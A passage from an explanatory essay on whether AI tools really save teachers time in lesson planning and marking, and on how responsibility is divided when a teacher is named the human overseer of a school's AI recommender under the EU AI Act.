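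Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, yet their preparation time fell by 24%. This is possible if they used it for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take much longer to prepare than reused ones. But teachers recorded their own time in diaries and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may come from how they filled in the diaries.

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reports that teachers in Indian government schools saved an average of two hours a week on lesson planning. This figure compares their planning time before and after they got the AI tool, so other changes may have contributed. Savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about four hours, and some teachers probably saved nothing. Part of the gain came from no longer writing out plans by hand to satisfy administrators. Curators also reviewed the AI's lesson plans before teachers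 customised them, so some of the checking had moved from teachers to curators.

Teachers' own accounts are less positive. For *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia and found that they did a lot of work reviewing, repairing and sometimes completely redoing AI output. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the reason, since these teachers had used such tools and felt confident with them. In *Fixing teachers’ problems?*, a follow-up with Swedish teachers, Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026) argue that much of this work depends on knowing a particular class, and that nobody can turn this knowledge into training data. Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish trial of AI for teachers, told The Hechinger Report, in a column that FutureEd republished, that fixing AI-made games and polls for his own university classes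 takes him as much time as the tool saves.

The interviews are consistent with the trials. A teacher using AI can finish 25 minutes earlier and still have spent much of the time correcting its output, and interviews can't measure how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The savings look smaller in marking. Jisc's pilot involves 38 colleges and universities, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach*. Participants used AI to reduce their workload, so they expected to be able to trust its output to some extent. There seemed little point in using it if they had to review both the student's work and the AI's feedback thoroughly, but a less thorough review could shrink to a glance and a click. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule of Jisc suggests that the benefit may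 be richer feedback for the same effort. This fits the American economics course, where teaching assistants spent as long on feedback with AI as without it but students revised their essays better.

The difference may arise because a teacher who reviews a lesson plan only has to read the plan, while one who reviews a mark also has to read the student's work, which is most of the job of marking.

The problem may be even worse for recommendations. Few teachers wrote a weekly plan for each of their 140 students before they had the software, so most of the time spent checking those plans is new work. The planning trials can't show that a recommender saves as much time as its review takes. If Mr Brandt saved as much planning time as the teachers with Aila did, he would have just about enough for the 50-minute scheme, but only if nobody gave him other work to fill that time.

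The time that AI saves teachers is often filled with more work. Tech & Learning's *Faster Isn’t Lighter* describes a social studies teacher who used AI to write more detailed feedback, which then stopped being optional. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, an evidence review, also concludes that the value of AI tools probably depends on what happens to the time they free up.

Aila saved the most time for newer teachers and those with less confidence in their subject or teaching knowledge. But Mishra (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, argues that experienced teachers quietly repair AI output while novices may not notice its errors. New teachers may have saved more time because planning takes them longer or because they checked less, and the overall quality result doesn't show which. Until this is known, it seems sensible to pair a new teacher with an experienced colleague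 for the course-level reviews and to count the colleague's time as well.

### Responsibility without control

Naming Mr Brandt as the overseer may mainly give everyone else someone to blame. He can't change the slip rate in the software, see what data the supplier used or cancel the contract. But if Tilda spends two weeks in the wrong unit, the supplier and the school can both point to his name next to the word "accepted".

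Critics see this in education policy more widely. *The ex-machination of teacher education* (2026) argues that AI policy turns teachers into "ethical gatekeepers". Roxana Mînzatu, the European commissioner who wrote the foreword to the guidelines for educators, similarly calls teachers "uniquely placed to act as ethical guardians for their students". She means it as praise, but teachers can do little as guardians if they can't block what an AI system does.

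Naming an overseer can also make a school less careful about the tool. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the scholar Ben Green's alternative, institutional oversight. The body that wants to use a system would have to justify and evaluate it, and the decision would then need democratic review and approval. For a school, this could mean publishing pilot results and asking its governing board to approve the purchase with teachers and parents present.

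The best reply is that people's duties should depend on their power over the system. In an interview in *AI Can Fail You*, published by the educational technology company Avallain, the researcher Helen Beetham points out that teachers, students, school leaders and AI developers have different powers to act and therefore different responsibilities. In Tilda's case, the supplier could have designed the quiz to repeat the question when an answer was right except for its sign. The school could have given Mr Brandt time to read every proposal to move a student out of the class's unit. He is at fault only if the software held the proposal for his review and showed him Monday's answers, and he had the two minutes he needed to look at them.

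The AI Act partly follows this principle, since it gives design duties to providers and staffing duties to schools. But Article 14 lets a provider meet its oversight duty by identifying measures for the school to carry out. A provider could therefore write "a teacher must review every recommendation" in its instructions and leave the school to find the 2 hours and 20 minutes this would take. Before buying the product, a school should read those instructions and calculate how much review time they would require for all its students.

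Dividing the duties can leave gaps. Bellwether's *Productive Struggle*, which deals with AI that gives students too much help, argues that teachers and students can't be left to solve that problem alone. It also warns that the market is so complex that nobody may be clearly responsible for the problem. A written list of duties, with a name beside each, would at least show which ones nobody has been assigned.

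Even so, the teacher should stay involved. Only Mr Brandt saw Tilda solve equations at the board, and neither Ms Lind nor the supplier could have known about it. Teachers' knowledge is also useful earlier. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU pushes for human-centred AI in education systems* reports that the Council wants teachers to have opportunities to help design and evaluate AI tools. The Council also urges member states to make sure that AI doesn't undermine teachers' autonomy or sustainable working conditions.

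Before he accepts the role, Mr Brandt could ask the head teacher to put in writing which outputs he has to review, how many minutes he has for them and what he may stop without asking. If he is given 50 minutes, the document should also state that about 114 proposals a week will reach students unread. The head teacher then has to decide whether that is acceptable, and if one of those proposals turns out to be wrong, it will be clear who made that decision.
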